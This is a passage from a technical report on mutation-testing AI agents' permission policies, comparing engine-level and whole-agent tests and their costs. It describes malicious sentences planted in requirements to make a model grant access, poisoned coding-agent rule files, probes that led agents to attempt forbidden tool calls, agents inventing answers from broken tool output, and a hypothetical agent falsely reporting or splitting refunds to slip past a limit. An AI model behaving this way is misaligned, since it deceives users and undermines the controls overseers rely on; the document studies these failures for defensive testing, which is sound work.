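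The repair requires each grant and denial in the graph to cite the sentence it came from, and the checker reports any that doesn't. When Habib and colleagues compared results on the same graphs with and without this check, they found that it raised detection of added grants from 0 to 100 per cent and overall detection to 915 of 918, or 99.7 per cent.

The improvement was larger than the two overall figures suggest, because two of the four graphs already had the repair when the team measured 93.1 per cent. If the checker had missed the added grants on all four, it would still have detected about 87 per cent of errors overall, despite missing every instance of one of the most dangerous kinds.

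All three remaining misses involved one link in CyberChair's graph that was wrong before the mutation. The checker had already flagged that link, so a second error there made no visible difference. In a separate trial, the checker detected all 2,323 mutations of links without such a flaw. This is a reason to fix every known error in a policy before mutating it.

The repair also has a limit. It checks that a grant has a source, but not that the source is trustworthy. Habib and colleagues planted 24 malicious sentences in the CyberChair requirements. Some openly granted access, and others contained instructions to the language model. The model produced the attacker's intended grant in 16 cases. In 19 cases it produced a well-formed link of some kind, which the checker would accept because the link came from a sentence in the document.

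### Seeded errors and real ones

Almost none of these experiments measured how well tests catch real mistakes, as opposed to ones introduced deliberately. The XACML studies and the 2008 study treated the existing policy as correct and looked for differences from it. This is a fair way to compare two sets of tests on the same mutants, but it doesn't estimate how many real mistakes either set would catch. Pretschner and colleagues say that the relationship between their mutants and real faults still needs to be investigated.

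TEXT2NGAC is a small exception, because four of its twelve operators imitate errors that its language models had made. The checker detected between 96.7 and 99.2 per cent of the mutants for three of these operators, but only 11 of the 120 mutants for the fourth, parent replacement. Habib and colleagues then tried another check, which flags a grant if its source sentence names something more specific than the grant's target. It caught 114 of the 120, but also flagged between 2.3 and 5.3 per cent of the correct grants, which a person would have to review.

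Habib and colleagues scored 714 sentences and found only seven errors left by the models, too few to estimate a detection rate for real errors. One came from an iTrust sentence saying that health workers must enter a patient's identification number and then "enter or edit demographic information". From this, the model wrongly derived permission to edit the number as well, which another sentence forbids. The checker detected the contradiction, but it would have missed the error if the requirements had not included that other sentence.

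The course-registration graph had a different problem. Two sentences allow students to register for courses, and a third forbids it after registration closes. The model recorded each sentence correctly, but the simplified format it used had no place for the deadline, so the graph both granted and denied the same action. None of the twelve operators removes a time limit. The checker found this error only because the missing deadline produced a contradiction.

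Another case is not clearly an error. A sentence in the iTrust requirements says that health workers receive messages in their inbox. The reference answer gives them permission to read "system", while the model let them read the inbox. Habib and colleagues count this as a model error, although they consider both readings defensible. The model's reading looks safer. The released graph still contains that reading and passes all 1,184 of the checker's tests.

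They also loaded this graph into a reference policy engine from the US standards institute NIST and sent it 55 requests. The engine returned the expected answer every time, including 31 denials. But they had worked out the expected answers from the same graph, so the answers would have matched even if the graph had given the wrong people access.

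## Do the tests written for AI agents catch seeded permission errors?

In the experiments on conventional policies, each test sent a fixed request to the policy. A test of a whole agent usually starts with a message from an imaginary user, and the language model then chooses which tools to call. The tester no longer controls which requests reach the policy engine, so a test meant to check a restriction may never trigger it. In a November 2026 mutation study, Kahani and Bagherzadeh measured how many seeded errors such tests catch. Their study provides the most direct evidence so far on tests of agents' permissions, although some of its scores are less meaningful than they seem.

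### Ten workflows and four sets of tests

The study used ten multi-agent workflows written with OpenAI's Agents SDK, some from OpenAI's own examples and others from public projects. Together they contain 49 agents, 47 tools, 65 permitted agent-tool pairs, 248 restricted pairs and 41 handoffs. Kahani and Bagherzadeh count each agent, pair and handoff as one item to test, for a total of 403. A small OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-mini, wrote one user message for each item and also ran the agents.

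The airline customer-service workflow has 13 items: three agents to reach, two permitted uses of a tool, four handoffs and four restricted pairs. The messages for the four restricted pairs are meant as denial tests, written to lead the agent towards the forbidden tool. The other nine messages are requests for things the workflow should do.

The four sets of tests differ only in which items they include:

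| Tests | Items included |
|---|---|
| Developer-style | Agents within two handoffs of the first agent, and the tools those agents may use |
| Task-success | One message to reach each agent, and one that needs a tool the agent may use |
| Random | A tenth of all items |
| Full | All 403 items |

The fourteen operators produced 1,873 mutants. Kahani and Bagherzadeh kept at most 50 per operator in each workflow, or ten per operator in the largest, which left 1,084. To save money, they ran each mutant only on the tests that concern the changed element. They ran every test three times and used the majority result, because a language model may act differently each time. The whole study took 29,601 agent runs.

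### Three ways of counting a kill

Suppose a mutant of the airline workflow removes the handoff from the triage agent to the question-answering agent. A passenger's question about baggage leads to a handoff and a lookup in the original workflow, but to neither in the mutant. This difference counts as changed coordination, a criterion that compares which tools, handoffs and blocked calls occurred in the two runs but ignores their order.

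The second criterion, changed outcome, also includes the order of events and whether the agent completed the task or replied that it couldn't. If the lookup tool starts returning errors, the agent still calls it, so the coordination may look the same, but the agent can no longer answer the question.

The third criterion is the most relevant to permissions. Under it, a mutant counts as killed if a run of it makes a successful call that the original policy forbids, such as a seat change by the question-answering agent.

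All three criteria need a detailed record of the run, which an ordinary test may not check. A task-success test that looks only at the final reply will pass if the agent makes a forbidden call and then replies normally. The study's scores therefore reflect what someone could detect with these messages by comparing full records, and real tests built on the same messages could do worse.

Even the outcome criterion does not check whether an answer is true. In their May 2026 coverage study, Kahani and Bagherzadeh made the airline tools return malformed output, and the agents sometimes invented plausible answers from it. The outcome criterion would probably count such an answer as a completed task.

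### How many errors the tests caught

| Tests | Changed coordination (983 mutants) | Changed outcome (1,010 mutants) | Forbidden call (177 mutants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-style | 0.717 | 0.725 | 0.559 |
| Task-success | 0.560 | 0.563 | 0.503 |
| Random | 0.488 | 0.506 | 0.401 |
| Full | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The last column covers the 177 mutants that let an agent do something the original policy forbids. Of these, 116 relax a restriction and 61 redirect a tool. The developer-style tests led to a forbidden call on 99 of the 177, the task-success tests on 89 and the random tests on 71. Even the best of these three smaller sets missed 78 mutants.

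The scores for single operators show which permission errors are hardest to catch. These use the outcome criterion:

| Seeded change | Mutants counted | Developer-style | Task-success | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighten a restriction (forbid a permitted tool) | 63 | 0.968 | 0.651 | 0.619 |
| Redirect a permission to another tool | 154 | 0.961 | 0.649 | 0.682 |
| Relax a restriction (permit a forbidden tool) | 125 | 0.616 | 0.568 | 0.488 |
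| Remove a restriction | 100 | 0.280 | 0.200 | 0.190 |

All three test sets caught tightened restrictions more often than relaxed ones, because losing a tool disrupts ordinary tasks and gaining one usually doesn't. This is probably also why they did well on redirected tools. A test can kill that kind of mutant by failing when the original tool is missing, even if it doesn't reveal access to the new one.

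Tests of ordinary tasks caught some relaxed restrictions because the model chooses what to request in response to the user's message. If the request were fixed, a test that expects a permit could not kill a mutant that only widens the policy. But when the airline mutant permits the question-answering agent to change seats, the agent sometimes chooses to do so while handling an ordinary message, and the test records a forbidden call.

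The score depends on the model as well as the tests. Kahani and Bagherzadeh point out that if a model never attempted a forbidden action on its own, the three smaller sets would score zero on forbidden calls. A model that attempts fewer forbidden actions could therefore lower the score of the same tests on the same mutants. An attacker could still exploit the excess permission by steering the agent with hidden instructions.

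This makes it hard to predict the results for stronger models. The study used a model from 2025, and no replication on a more capable one seems to have appeared. Kahani and Bagherzadeh expect the broad pattern to hold for other frameworks but say that nobody has yet tested other frameworks or models. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) ran agents on five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. His mutation operators change an agent's prompt, tools, model or context, and one removes a tool, but none changes a permission rule. He reports how the models differed in cost, speed and length of output, but gives no mutation scores. He says that experiments with deliberately introduced regressions are still in preparation.

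### Why the full set scores 1.000

The perfect scores in the bottom row follow from the definition. Kahani and Bagherzadeh count a mutant under a criterion only if at least one of the tests in the full set kills it under that criterion. For a set of tests $X$ and the full set $F$, the score is

$$\text{score}(X) = \frac{\text{number of mutants that } X \text{ kills}}{\text{number of mutants that } F \text{ kills}}.$$

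When $X$ is the full set, the numerator and denominator are equal, so it would score 1.000 even if its tests were poor, as long as they killed at least one mutant. Kahani and Bagherzadeh acknowledge this and present the full set as a reference point, so the useful result is how far below it the other sets score.

This differs from the mutation score, which excludes only equivalent mutants. Ten of the 126 relaxed restrictions never led to a forbidden call in the study, but each still permits an agent to use a tool that the original policy forbids, so none is equivalent. If we count them, the full set exposed a forbidden call on 116 of 126, or 92 per cent. Its kill ratio over all 1,084 mutants is 0.91 for changed coordination and 0.93 for changed outcome.

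The sets also differ greatly in size. The full set has 403 tests and the random set about 40. The task-success set has at most 98, because it includes no more than two per agent. On the airline workflow, the full set has 13 tests, the random set about one, and the task-success set five. Some of the gap between their scores must come from the number of tests, but the study doesn't show how much. Pretschner and colleagues avoided this problem in 2008 by comparing each method with the same number of random requests.

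Kahani and Bagherzadeh attribute much of the gap to denial tests, which they say only the full set contains. That can't be quite right, because a uniform sample of a tenth of all items should include about 25 of the 248 restricted pairs, and yet the random set scored lowest on forbidden calls. Measuring what denial tests contribute would require comparing sets of equal size with and without them.

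No developer wrote the developer-style tests. Kahani and Bagherzadeh built all three smaller sets as simple stand-ins for common practice, and the same model wrote every message. A real team might test its most dangerous tools more carefully than a two-handoff rule requires, or it might test far less, so the 0.559 figure does not estimate how well companies test their agents.

### Removed restrictions may be harmless

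Removing a restriction was the hardest change to detect, with scores between 0.190 and 0.280. Kahani and Bagherzadeh say this is because the change gives agents a capability they seldom use. But whether it grants any capability depends on the default for pairs that no rule covers.

The paper is inconsistent about whether agents can use a tool by default. It first says that the runtime makes every tool available and blocks only restricted pairs, in which case removing a restriction should let the call through. In the coverage study, an agent may use a tool only if the workflow explicitly permits it, which would explain why no removal led to a forbidden call. If the second description is correct, all 126 removals are harmless, and the tests correctly found no breach.

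The full set nevertheless killed 100 of them under the outcome criterion, which is puzzling. Removing the restriction might change how the agent responds to a request for the tool, or some of the kills might come from the model's ordinary variation between runs. A control experiment could score an unmodified workflow as if it were a mutant and count the false kills. Kahani and Bagherzadeh mention a rate of unreliable kills and an audit of equivalent mutants, but give no figures for either. Until someone explains these kills, the low scores for removed restrictions are weak evidence that tests overlook a dangerous error. The results for relaxed restrictions are much better evidence, because those mutants did lead to forbidden calls.

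The restrictions may also be unlike those in a carefully written policy. In all ten workflows, the permitted and restricted pairs together cover every combination of agent and tool. The program that extracted the workflows seems to have marked every pair as restricted unless the agent had the tool. If so, the study provides little evidence about prohibitions that someone wrote for a particular reason. It provides no evidence about limits on amounts, recipients or folders, because the rules cover only whole tools.

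### How often probing leads to a forbidden attempt

In May, Kahani and Bagherzadeh had examined how often agents attempt forbidden calls, using the same ten workflows without seeded permission errors. For each restricted pair, a language model wrote a message meant to get the agent to call the forbidden tool, without naming the tool. If the agent didn't attempt the call, the model revised the message based on what had happened, for up to five tries in total. Dummy tools recorded each attempt and returned a refusal.

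The probes produced the intended attempt on 23 of the 248 restricted pairs, about 9 per cent. The largest workflow has 132 of these pairs but produced only six of the attempts. The other nine workflows produced 17 attempts on 116 pairs, about 15 per cent. Four workflows had no successful probes. Some attempts were shortcuts, as when a coordinating agent called a search tool itself instead of passing the work to the search specialist.

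The airline workflow was among the four with no successful probes, but one of its agents attempted a forbidden call. One probe was meant to get the booking agent to use the lookup tool, but the triage agent tried to use it instead, which the policy also forbids. The study recorded this attempt but didn't count it because the probe targeted a different agent. The total of 23 successful probes may therefore understate how many restricted pairs the agents attempted.

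The generated messages also sometimes failed to trigger ordinary behavior. In the study's results table, they led to the intended use of a permitted tool for 45 of 65 pairs and to the intended handoff in 31 of 41 cases. The abstract gives 54 of 75 and 36 of 48, but only the table's totals match the number of pairs and handoffs in the workflows. Most failures involved agents more than one handoff from the start, specialists with overlapping roles, or tools that the test software couldn't call in the ordinary way. Each result comes from a single run, so another run might give somewhat different numbers.

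The May results also affect how to interpret the full November set. That set includes a message for every item, but a message may fail to exercise the item it was written for. If a team generates one denial test per restricted pair and all the tests pass, most of the restrictions may still never have had to block anything.

The two studies appear to conflict. In May, few probes produced a forbidden attempt, while in November, 116 of 126 relaxed restrictions led to a forbidden call. One possible reason is that relaxing a restriction makes the tool one of the agent's own, so the agent uses it more readily. Another is that agents had more chances to make the call in November, which averaged about 27 runs per mutant, than in May, which allowed five tries. The studies don't separate these explanations. If the first is right, a tester could easily miss a broken enforcement point when the agent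 still treats the tool as off limits.

### Errors in the software that enforces the policy

A correct policy can fail to protect a system if the software that applies it is faulty. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* reports an experiment that left the policy unchanged and seeded errors into the policy engine and the enforcement points. The four enforcement points are a wrapper inside the agent's program, a gateway in front of a tool server, a web proxy, and a hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call. The system's author also tested it, so the results need confirmation on other systems.

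The first part of the experiment injected ten kinds of fault, such as forwarding a call that the engine had denied, into the last three enforcement points. The tests flagged all 2,660 cases in which a fault could make a difference. But the faults came from the tests' own catalogue, so this result shows only that the tests catch the faults they were designed to catch.

One of these faults dropped a call's arguments before the request reached the engine. In 97 of 217 cases, the engine gave the same decision without the arguments. The tests caught the fault in those cases only because they also compared the request with the original call. Tests that checked only decisions would have passed, and the fault would have become dangerous as soon as somebody added a rule about the missing argument.

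The tests did less well against small changes to the source code of the enforcement points, where 73 of 149 mutants survived. The tests caught 55 of the others only because the mutant produced no decision, usually because the engine rejected its incomplete request. Many survivors were probably equivalent to the original code or in code that the tests never ran, but the author also found real gaps. For example, the packaged tests would not detect an enforcement point that stopped reporting whose authority the agent was acting under.

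As an unusual safeguard, the policy engine evaluates each request with two separate implementations and returns no decision if they disagree about which rules failed. The author made 350 mutants of this code, of which 343 gave a result. In 228 of them, the two implementations disagreed on at least one request, so the error would block some calls instead of wrongly permitting them. Another 86 mutants, or 25 per cent, survived every test, but an unknown number of these are equivalent to the original code.

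Comparing two implementations is the weakest safeguard where both rely on the same code, because one mistake can then change both answers in the same way. Of 108 mutants in the shared code, 38 survived. Another five were caught only by an expected answer that someone had written down, so the comparison can't fully replace written answers.

The study also found a real defect. When a call's arguments included a whole number of $2^{53}$ or more, the coding agent's hook never queried the policy engine. Under the default settings, the hook returned no verdict, and the call continued to the coding agent's own permission check with no decision recorded. The packaged tests had flagged every injected fault but missed this defect. The author found it only after adding 1,360 generated requests with unusual values.

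*Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) reports a smaller experiment on software that supervises an agent's tool use. Each of its five mutants disables one mechanism, and one makes the system ignore denials. The tests detected all five mutants, but only four of the 43 tests failed on the mutant that ignores denials. The paper acknowledges that five mutants are too few to show that the tests are adequate.

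Some developers show in advance that each seeded error changes behavior. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a checker for goals that agents set themselves. Its mutants include errors in identity, resource scope and forbidden conditions, and each comes with a minimal example that exposes the error and the expected reason for rejection. The example proves that the mutant is not equivalent to the original, so developers don't have to infer this from the tests they are evaluating.

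### Mutants chosen by someone else

Tests tend to look better when the people who wrote them also choose the errors to seed. *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites* (Xu and Tao, 2026) examines tests for software that keeps an agent's chat sessions consistent, for example by keeping one session's messages out of another. The errors in that study don't concern permissions, but the method would also work for permission errors.

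Xu and Tao began with eleven checks. A correct version of the software passed them all, and a version with many faults failed eight. People usually offer this kind of evidence for such checks. But when Xu and Tao removed only the step that recognises repeated events, every check still passed. A second safeguard discarded the repeated events in every test, so the checks didn't detect that the first was missing. Similarly, the support agent's refund limit could keep tests from detecting that its forbid rule had been deleted.

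They added a twelfth check for this error and froze the set. They then asked an outside reader who had not seen the test inputs to specify ten new mutants. The frozen checks killed five. Three of the survivors failed the necessity constraint because no test input made the changed code behave differently from the original. The other two corrupted the software's internal state but failed at propagation, because the difference never reached anything the checks could observe.

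Before writing more tests, Xu and Tao listed the kinds of input that were missing and predicted which surviving mutant each would expose. They then added one test for each gap, and these killed all five survivors. They don't treat the resulting ten out of ten as a second measurement, because they wrote the new tests with those mutants in mind. They also caution that the reader chose the mutants to be difficult, so the original five out of ten doesn't estimate how many everyday mistakes the checks would catch.

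*Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) describes another way to separate the mutants from the tests. A coding agent adds faults to another agent's prompt that a careless developer might have introduced. A separate probe checks whether each change affects the agent's behavior, and 87 per cent did. The mutation score is the share of the mutants passing this check that the ordinary tests catch. Because the probe determines which mutants count, no set of tests gets a perfect score automatically. For permission policies in Cedar, a solver could replace the probe and exclude only the equivalent mutants.

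### Deleting permissions that an agent may not need

When a narrowing mutant survives, the usual response is to add a test that needs the lost permission, but the agent may never have needed it. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to look for malicious instructions in the rule files that coding agents read when they work on a project. An attacker can use such a file to make the agent request access unrelated to its task.

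A language model first translates the rule file into a list of permissions. Aletheia then runs the agent once with all of them and once more for each permission, with only that permission missing. The instructions and the task stay the same. Let $A$ be the access that the agent has with every permission and $A_{-p}$ its access without permission $p$. The method calls $p$ unnecessary for the task when

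$$\text{both runs pass the task's tests} \quad\text{and}\quad A_{-p} \subsetneq A.$$

The second condition excludes equivalent mutants. If the agent may read a whole folder, deleting its separate permission to read one file in that folder removes no access, so a successful run would not show whether the agent needs the file.

Shi and colleagues tested Aletheia on 314 rule files that contained attacks and 85 harmless ones. It flagged all of the attacks and three of the harmless files. Each file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average. However, every run used the same Python task, and other tasks may need permissions that this one doesn't. A failed run also doesn't prove that the agent needs the missing permission, because the model may have failed for another reason. Finally, an agent may be able to lose either of two permissions but not both. For example, an agent with two editing tools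 can do without either one, but may fail without both.

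## Should the tests run against the policy engine or the whole agent?

A failed agent run is hard to interpret because either the policy or the model may have caused the failure. Testers can rule out the model by sending requests directly to the policy engine, but then they can't detect calls that bypass the engine. The choice also affects how reliably the tests find errors and how much they cost to run.

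### Three places to test

The support agent's $50 refund limit can be tested at three levels. To test the policy engine, the tester sends it a request for a $51 refund and checks that it returns deny. To test the enforcement point, the tester gives a tool call for a $51 refund to the program that normally carries out the model's calls, and checks that the refund tool doesn't run. This program handles a call the same way whether a model or a person wrote it, so the test needs no model. To test the whole agent, the tester writes a message from a customer who wants $51 back, lets the model decide what to do, and examines its calls and reply.

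| Place | What the tester supplies | What the tester checks | Errors this can reveal | Errors this misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy engine | A request | Permit or deny | Wrong rules, limits and defaults | Calls that bypass the engine; denials that the enforcement point ignores |
| Enforcement point | A tool call | Whether the tool runs, and with which arguments | Missing checks, lost arguments, ignored denials, skipped approvals | Routes to the tool that the tester didn't think of |
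| Whole agent | A message or a task | The calls, their results and the reply | Unexpected routes to a forbidden result; bad reactions to a denial | Excess permissions that the model happens not to use |

Only tests against the whole agent show what the model does after a denial. It might explain the limit to the customer, claim that the refund went through, or issue two refunds of $26 instead. The last reaction would reveal a flaw in the policy, which limits each refund but not their total.

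Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* (ACS) clearly separates the first two places. ACS is open-source software that evaluates policies at eight points in an agent's work, such as just before a tool call or just after the result comes back. It returns a verdict, which the host (the program that runs the agent) must enforce. Microsoft's announcement of ACS includes an engine test for an agent that may not email outsiders. The test gives ACS a call with an external address and checks that the verdict is deny. It runs no model and sends no email, and it would still pass if the host ignored the verdict.

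### How often a whole-agent test sees a widening error

Suppose a mutant raises the refund limit to $500, and that a certain test message leads the model to attempt a refund above $50 in 20 per cent of runs. Under Kahani and Bagherzadeh's majority rule, the test kills the mutant only if this happens in at least two of three runs. If the runs are independent, the probability of a kill is

$$3(0.2)^2(0.8) + (0.2)^3 = 0.104.$$

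The probability of seeing the refund at least once in three runs is $1 - 0.8^3 = 0.488$. In general, if the forbidden call occurs with probability $p$ in each run, the number of runs needed to see it with 95 per cent probability is

$$n = \left\lceil \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \right\rceil.$$

For $p = 0.2$ this gives 14 runs. The number grows quickly as the model attempts the call less often:

| Chance of the forbidden call in one run | Seen in at least two of three runs | Seen in at least one of three runs | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
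|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.875 | 5 |
| 20% | 0.104 | 0.488 | 14 |
| 5% | 0.007 | 0.143 | 59 |
| 1% | 0.0003 | 0.030 | 299 |

Sending the policy engine a request for a $51 refund shows in one attempt whether the policy blocks it, because a deterministic engine always gives the same answer to the same request. Three runs of the whole agent without a forbidden call are much weaker evidence, since at the usual 95 per cent confidence level the model could still attempt the call in up to 63 per cent of runs.

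Extra runs don't help if the tester keeps the majority rule. With five runs and a threshold of three, the probability of a kill at $p = 0.2$ falls from 0.104 to 0.058. Majority voting makes sense for differences that could also arise by chance, such as a changed order of tool calls. But if the original policy blocks a forbidden call every time, a single success shows that the mutant differs.

For the same number of runs, the choice of rule can greatly change the chance of killing a mutant. Kahani and Bagherzadeh averaged about 27 runs per mutant, or nine tests with three runs each. If each test had a 20 per cent chance of triggering the forbidden call on each run, the majority rule would kill the mutant with probability 0.63. Counting a single forbidden call as a kill would raise this to 0.998.

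### Deciding a kill by statistics

*AgentAssay* replaces voting with a statistical comparison of the original agent and the mutant. Each test receives a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive, depending on whether the confidence interval for its pass rate lies above the required rate, below it or across it. An agent that passes 90 of 100 runs against a required rate of 85 per cent is still "inconclusive", while 180 of 200 is a pass. A test kills a mutant in any of three cases:

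- The verdict changes.
- The pass rates differ by a set minimum, and the difference is statistically significant.
- The distribution of outputs, or of features such as the tools used, differs significantly.

This works well for errors that make an agent worse at its job, but less well for widening errors, since an agent with a raised refund limit may complete its tasks just as often as before. Significance tests also require more evidence than necessary here. Three forbidden refunds in 14 runs of the mutant, against none in 14 runs of the original, would not be significant at the 5 per cent level, even though a single forbidden refund proves that the policy has changed.

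The treatment of equivalent mutants is a bigger problem. *AgentAssay* presumes a mutant is equivalent and leaves it out of the mutation score if a set number of trials shows no significant difference. This could exclude a widening mutant whose extra permission the model seldom uses. The score would then rise because the tests had missed a dangerous error.

*AgentAssay* also needs fewer runs because it uses sequential testing, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In its experiments, this took 22 runs per check instead of a fixed 100, but the agents passed every run, and neither sequential nor fixed-size testing detected any change in behavior. Another method, which compares tool use, length, cost and similar features, had a detection rate of 0.86 according to the results table. The experiments included no known fault, so some of these detections may be false alarms.

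For a forbidden call, sequential testing can be much simpler. The tester stops at the first success, or after 14 runs if there is none. At $p = 0.2$, this takes fewer than five runs on average.

### Calls that never reach the engine

The case for testing the engine depends on every call reaching it. Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths*, published in August 2026, describes a demonstration in which some calls did not. A bank's support agent had a correct, tested authorization check for deposit accounts. Services for loans, brokerage and client records were added later, and none of them called the check. No engine test could have revealed the gap, because the check returned the right answer whenever a service called it.

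Microsoft found the gap with ASSERT, an open-source tool that builds whole-agent tests from a written requirement. According to Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT*, the tool turns the requirement into a list of permitted and forbidden behaviors, which people can edit. It then generates single messages and longer conversations, runs the agent on them and records its tool calls. A language model judges each record against the list and cites the action that led to its judgment.

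Microsoft compared two remedies on the same 72 prompts. A sterner prompt reduced the agent's forbidden behavior from 8 to 6 per cent of cases. An ACS rule that applied to every service reduced it to zero without blocking legitimate requests. If the percentages refer to all 72 prompts, the sterner prompt prevented only two violations. That difference is too small to rely on, because ASSERT's judges typically agree with human reviewers in only 80 to 90 per cent of cases. Even zero violations in 72 prompts is compatible with a true rate of about 4 per cent. The ACS rule's determinism and its coverage of the services that the check had missed are better evidence for it.

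The published part of that rule denies access to records with a sensitive risk tier but treats a record with no risk tier as "standard". Unless another rule covers this case, a future service that omits the field would expose its sensitive records. An engine test with the field missing would reveal the problem, but only a test of the new service would show whether its records have the field.

Whole-agent tests are also necessary where no fixed rule can decide whether to allow a request. In a second experiment, customers pressed the bank's agent with unverified claims of authority, and no field in the request distinguished them from legitimate customers. Microsoft tried a stricter prompt and a classifier, a model that labels each request, on 120 new cases. Both eliminated the forbidden behavior, but the agent mishandled 47 per cent of the cases it should have served with the stricter prompt,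 compared with 27 per cent with the classifier. An engine test with a made-up label would check the rule that uses the label, but not whether the classifier labels requests correctly.

Commercial agent products have had enforcement failures too, in which the rules were right but some route around the check stayed open.

### Finding access checks outside the engine

Older software had the same problem, because programmers often wrote access checks directly into application code. *Test-Driven Assessment of Access Control in Legacy Applications* (Le Traon, Mouelhi and colleagues, 2008) proposed a simple way to find such checks. The tester sets the policy engine to permit everything and tries every combination of role, action, resource and context. Any refusal must come from elsewhere in the application. Then the tester sets the engine to deny everything, and any request that still succeeds has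 bypassed it. Neither step needs an oracle, because the tester can find these problems without knowing the correct policy.

In one example, a library's policy engine could allow weekend borrowing, but a line deep in the borrowing code would still block it. Another restriction is an accident of the program's design. A secretary can't update staff accounts, whatever the policy permits, because the program doesn't connect the secretary's part of the code to them.

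Le Traon and colleagues also changed the policies of three applications and tested whether each change took effect. Each change added or removed a single permission or prohibition, much like a mutant. Without edits to the code, 20 of 56 changes worked in a meeting system and 12 of 34 worked in an auction system. All the changes worked in the third application, a library system that the team had built to avoid the problem.

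Every change that failed was an attempt to relax the policy, and it failed because of the application's design. A mutant that widens such a policy changes the engine's answer but gives nobody new access. That protection is accidental and may disappear when someone redesigns the application, so an engine test that kills the mutant is still worth having. Because the study found no route that granted access against the policy, it doesn't show how well the method detects bypasses, which are the greater danger for agents.

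El Kateb, Elrakaiby and colleagues (2013), in *Access control enforcement testing*, looked for missing checks more directly. They analysed an application's code to list the sensitive operations that a policy might need to control. They then ran the application with mutations to check whether it enforced the policy for each operation and to find the enforcement point responsible. They validated the approach on one application.

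Both methods carry over to agents. A developer can list every tool, replace the tools with harmless dummies, set the engine to deny everything, and send one call to each tool by every known route. If a dummy runs, the call has bypassed the policy. In the bank's case, a single request for a loan record would have revealed the gap. ACS makes this easier because it has a policy type for testing that returns fixed answers. The developer can then set the engine to permit everything, to find restrictions that depend on code elsewhere and might disappear without any change to the policy.

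### Approval and logging steps

Some rules permit or deny an action and also require another, which security researchers call an obligation. An agent might need a person's approval before it transfers money, and might have to write a log entry afterwards. The engine can indicate that approval is necessary, but other software has to request it, wait for the answer and act on it.

*Testing Obligation Policy Enforcement using Mutation Analysis* (Elrakaiby, Mouelhi and Le Traon, 2012) applied mutation testing to obligations in a meeting system. Users had to accept the terms before joining a meeting, press a button to keep the floor while speaking, and send a report after they finished. Each obligation has a condition that activates it, one that ends it and one that counts as a violation, usually a missed deadline. The mutation operators delete an obligation, assign it to a different role, change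 or negate its activating condition, or swap two of its conditions.

The team wrote 21 tests, three for each of seven rules. For each rule, one test checked that the obligation became active, one that the system detected a violation, and one that it detected fulfilment. The tests killed 46 of 54 mutants, including all those that deleted an obligation, negated its condition or swapped two conditions.

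According to Elrakaiby and colleagues, the eight survivors all added obligations or extended them to more people. The tests covered only the people and situations that the rules mentioned, so they couldn't detect an obligation that applied where it shouldn't. But four of the survivors came from an operator that narrows the activating condition, which doesn't quite fit this explanation. If those mutants did narrow it, the tests would also miss some cases in which the system no longer imposes a required obligation.

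For an agent, a policy that is too permissive is more dangerous than one that is too strict. If a mutant requires approval only for transfers on working days, the agent can move money unsupervised at weekends, whereas an extra approval step only slows the agent down. A swapped condition also corresponds to a realistic error, where the system asks for approval after the transfer has gone through.

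The three scenarios can be tested at the enforcement point. The transfer tool must not run while the approval is pending. If the person refuses, it must never run, and if the person agrees, it must run once with the arguments the person saw. ACS adds a fourth case, because its "escalate" verdict requires the host to seek approval and to block the action if no approval system is available. An engine test would only confirm that the verdict was "escalate", so all four tests have to check the tool itself.

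Log entries also need to be supplemented with direct checks. By default, ACS records decisions and reasons but leaves out tool call arguments to protect sensitive data. Such a log can confirm that the engine permitted a refund, but not that the refund was for $30. A test that checks the amount must read it from the refund tool's records.

### What the tests cost

Kahani and Bagherzadeh's mutation study needed 29,601 agent runs for 1,084 mutants. With 14 runs per test instead of three, it would have needed about 138,000. *AgentAssay* assumes a price of 15 cents per run in its example of a customer support agent. At that price, the two totals would cost about $4,400 and $20,700. *AgentAssay* estimates $5 to $15 per run for complex agents on leading models, which would put even the smaller total above $148,000.

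Testing the whole agent also takes time. In *AgentAssay*'s fairly simple scenarios, a run with GPT-5.2 took 2.3 seconds on average, so 29,601 runs would take about 19 hours one after another. Workflows with several agents and real tools would take longer.

Engine tests take almost no time by comparison. *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, a description of Microsoft's software for controlling agents, gives a median of 0.012 milliseconds for a decision on a single rule. If Kahani and Bagherzadeh's 1,873 mutants were all policy mutants, and each of the 403 tests sent the engine one request per mutant, the engine would make about 755,000 decisions. At that speed, they would take about nine seconds, plus the time to load each mutant. Larger policies would take longer, but hardly long enough to justify leaving mutants out.

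### Choosing mutants for the slower tests

When tests are slow, testers have to choose which mutants to run them on. *Mutation testing for the agentic era* (April 2026), from the software security auditor Trail of Bits, gives the example of a five-minute test suite that takes 83 hours to run on 1,000 mutants.

Trail of Bits ranks mutants by severity to save time. In its tool for Solidity, a language for blockchain programs, the most severe mutants replace a statement with one that aborts the program. The next most severe remove a line, and the mildest make subtle changes such as swapping an operator. If a severe mutant of a line survives, the tool skips the milder ones for that line, because the survival is already evidence that the line lacks tests.

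For widening mutants of a permission policy, this shortcut can be exact. Suppose a severe mutant removes the refund limit and a mild one raises it to $500. The severe mutant permits everything the mild one does, so any denial test that kills the mild mutant also kills the severe one. If the severe mutant survives the denial tests, the mild one must too. But a tester who has killed the severe mutant still needs to run the mild one, because a test that expects a $1,000 refund to be denied kills only the severe mutant.

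Trail of Bits also recommends two-phase campaigns, which run fast tests on every mutant and then the full set on the survivors. For policies, it's better to follow the engine tests with a solver than with more agent runs. The agent might expose a surviving mutant by luck, but a solver can find a request that is certain to expose it, or prove that the mutant is equivalent. Any request the solver finds can then be added to the engine tests.

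Random sampling works well for estimating a score. If tests kill 80 of 100 randomly chosen mutants, the score for all mutants is probably between 0.72 and 0.88. Sampling is much worse at finding particular gaps. Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran at most ten mutants per operator on their largest workflow, which has 132 restricted pairs. They therefore never tried relaxing 122 of those restrictions, almost half of the 248 in the whole study, though an engine test could have covered them all.

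### An order of work

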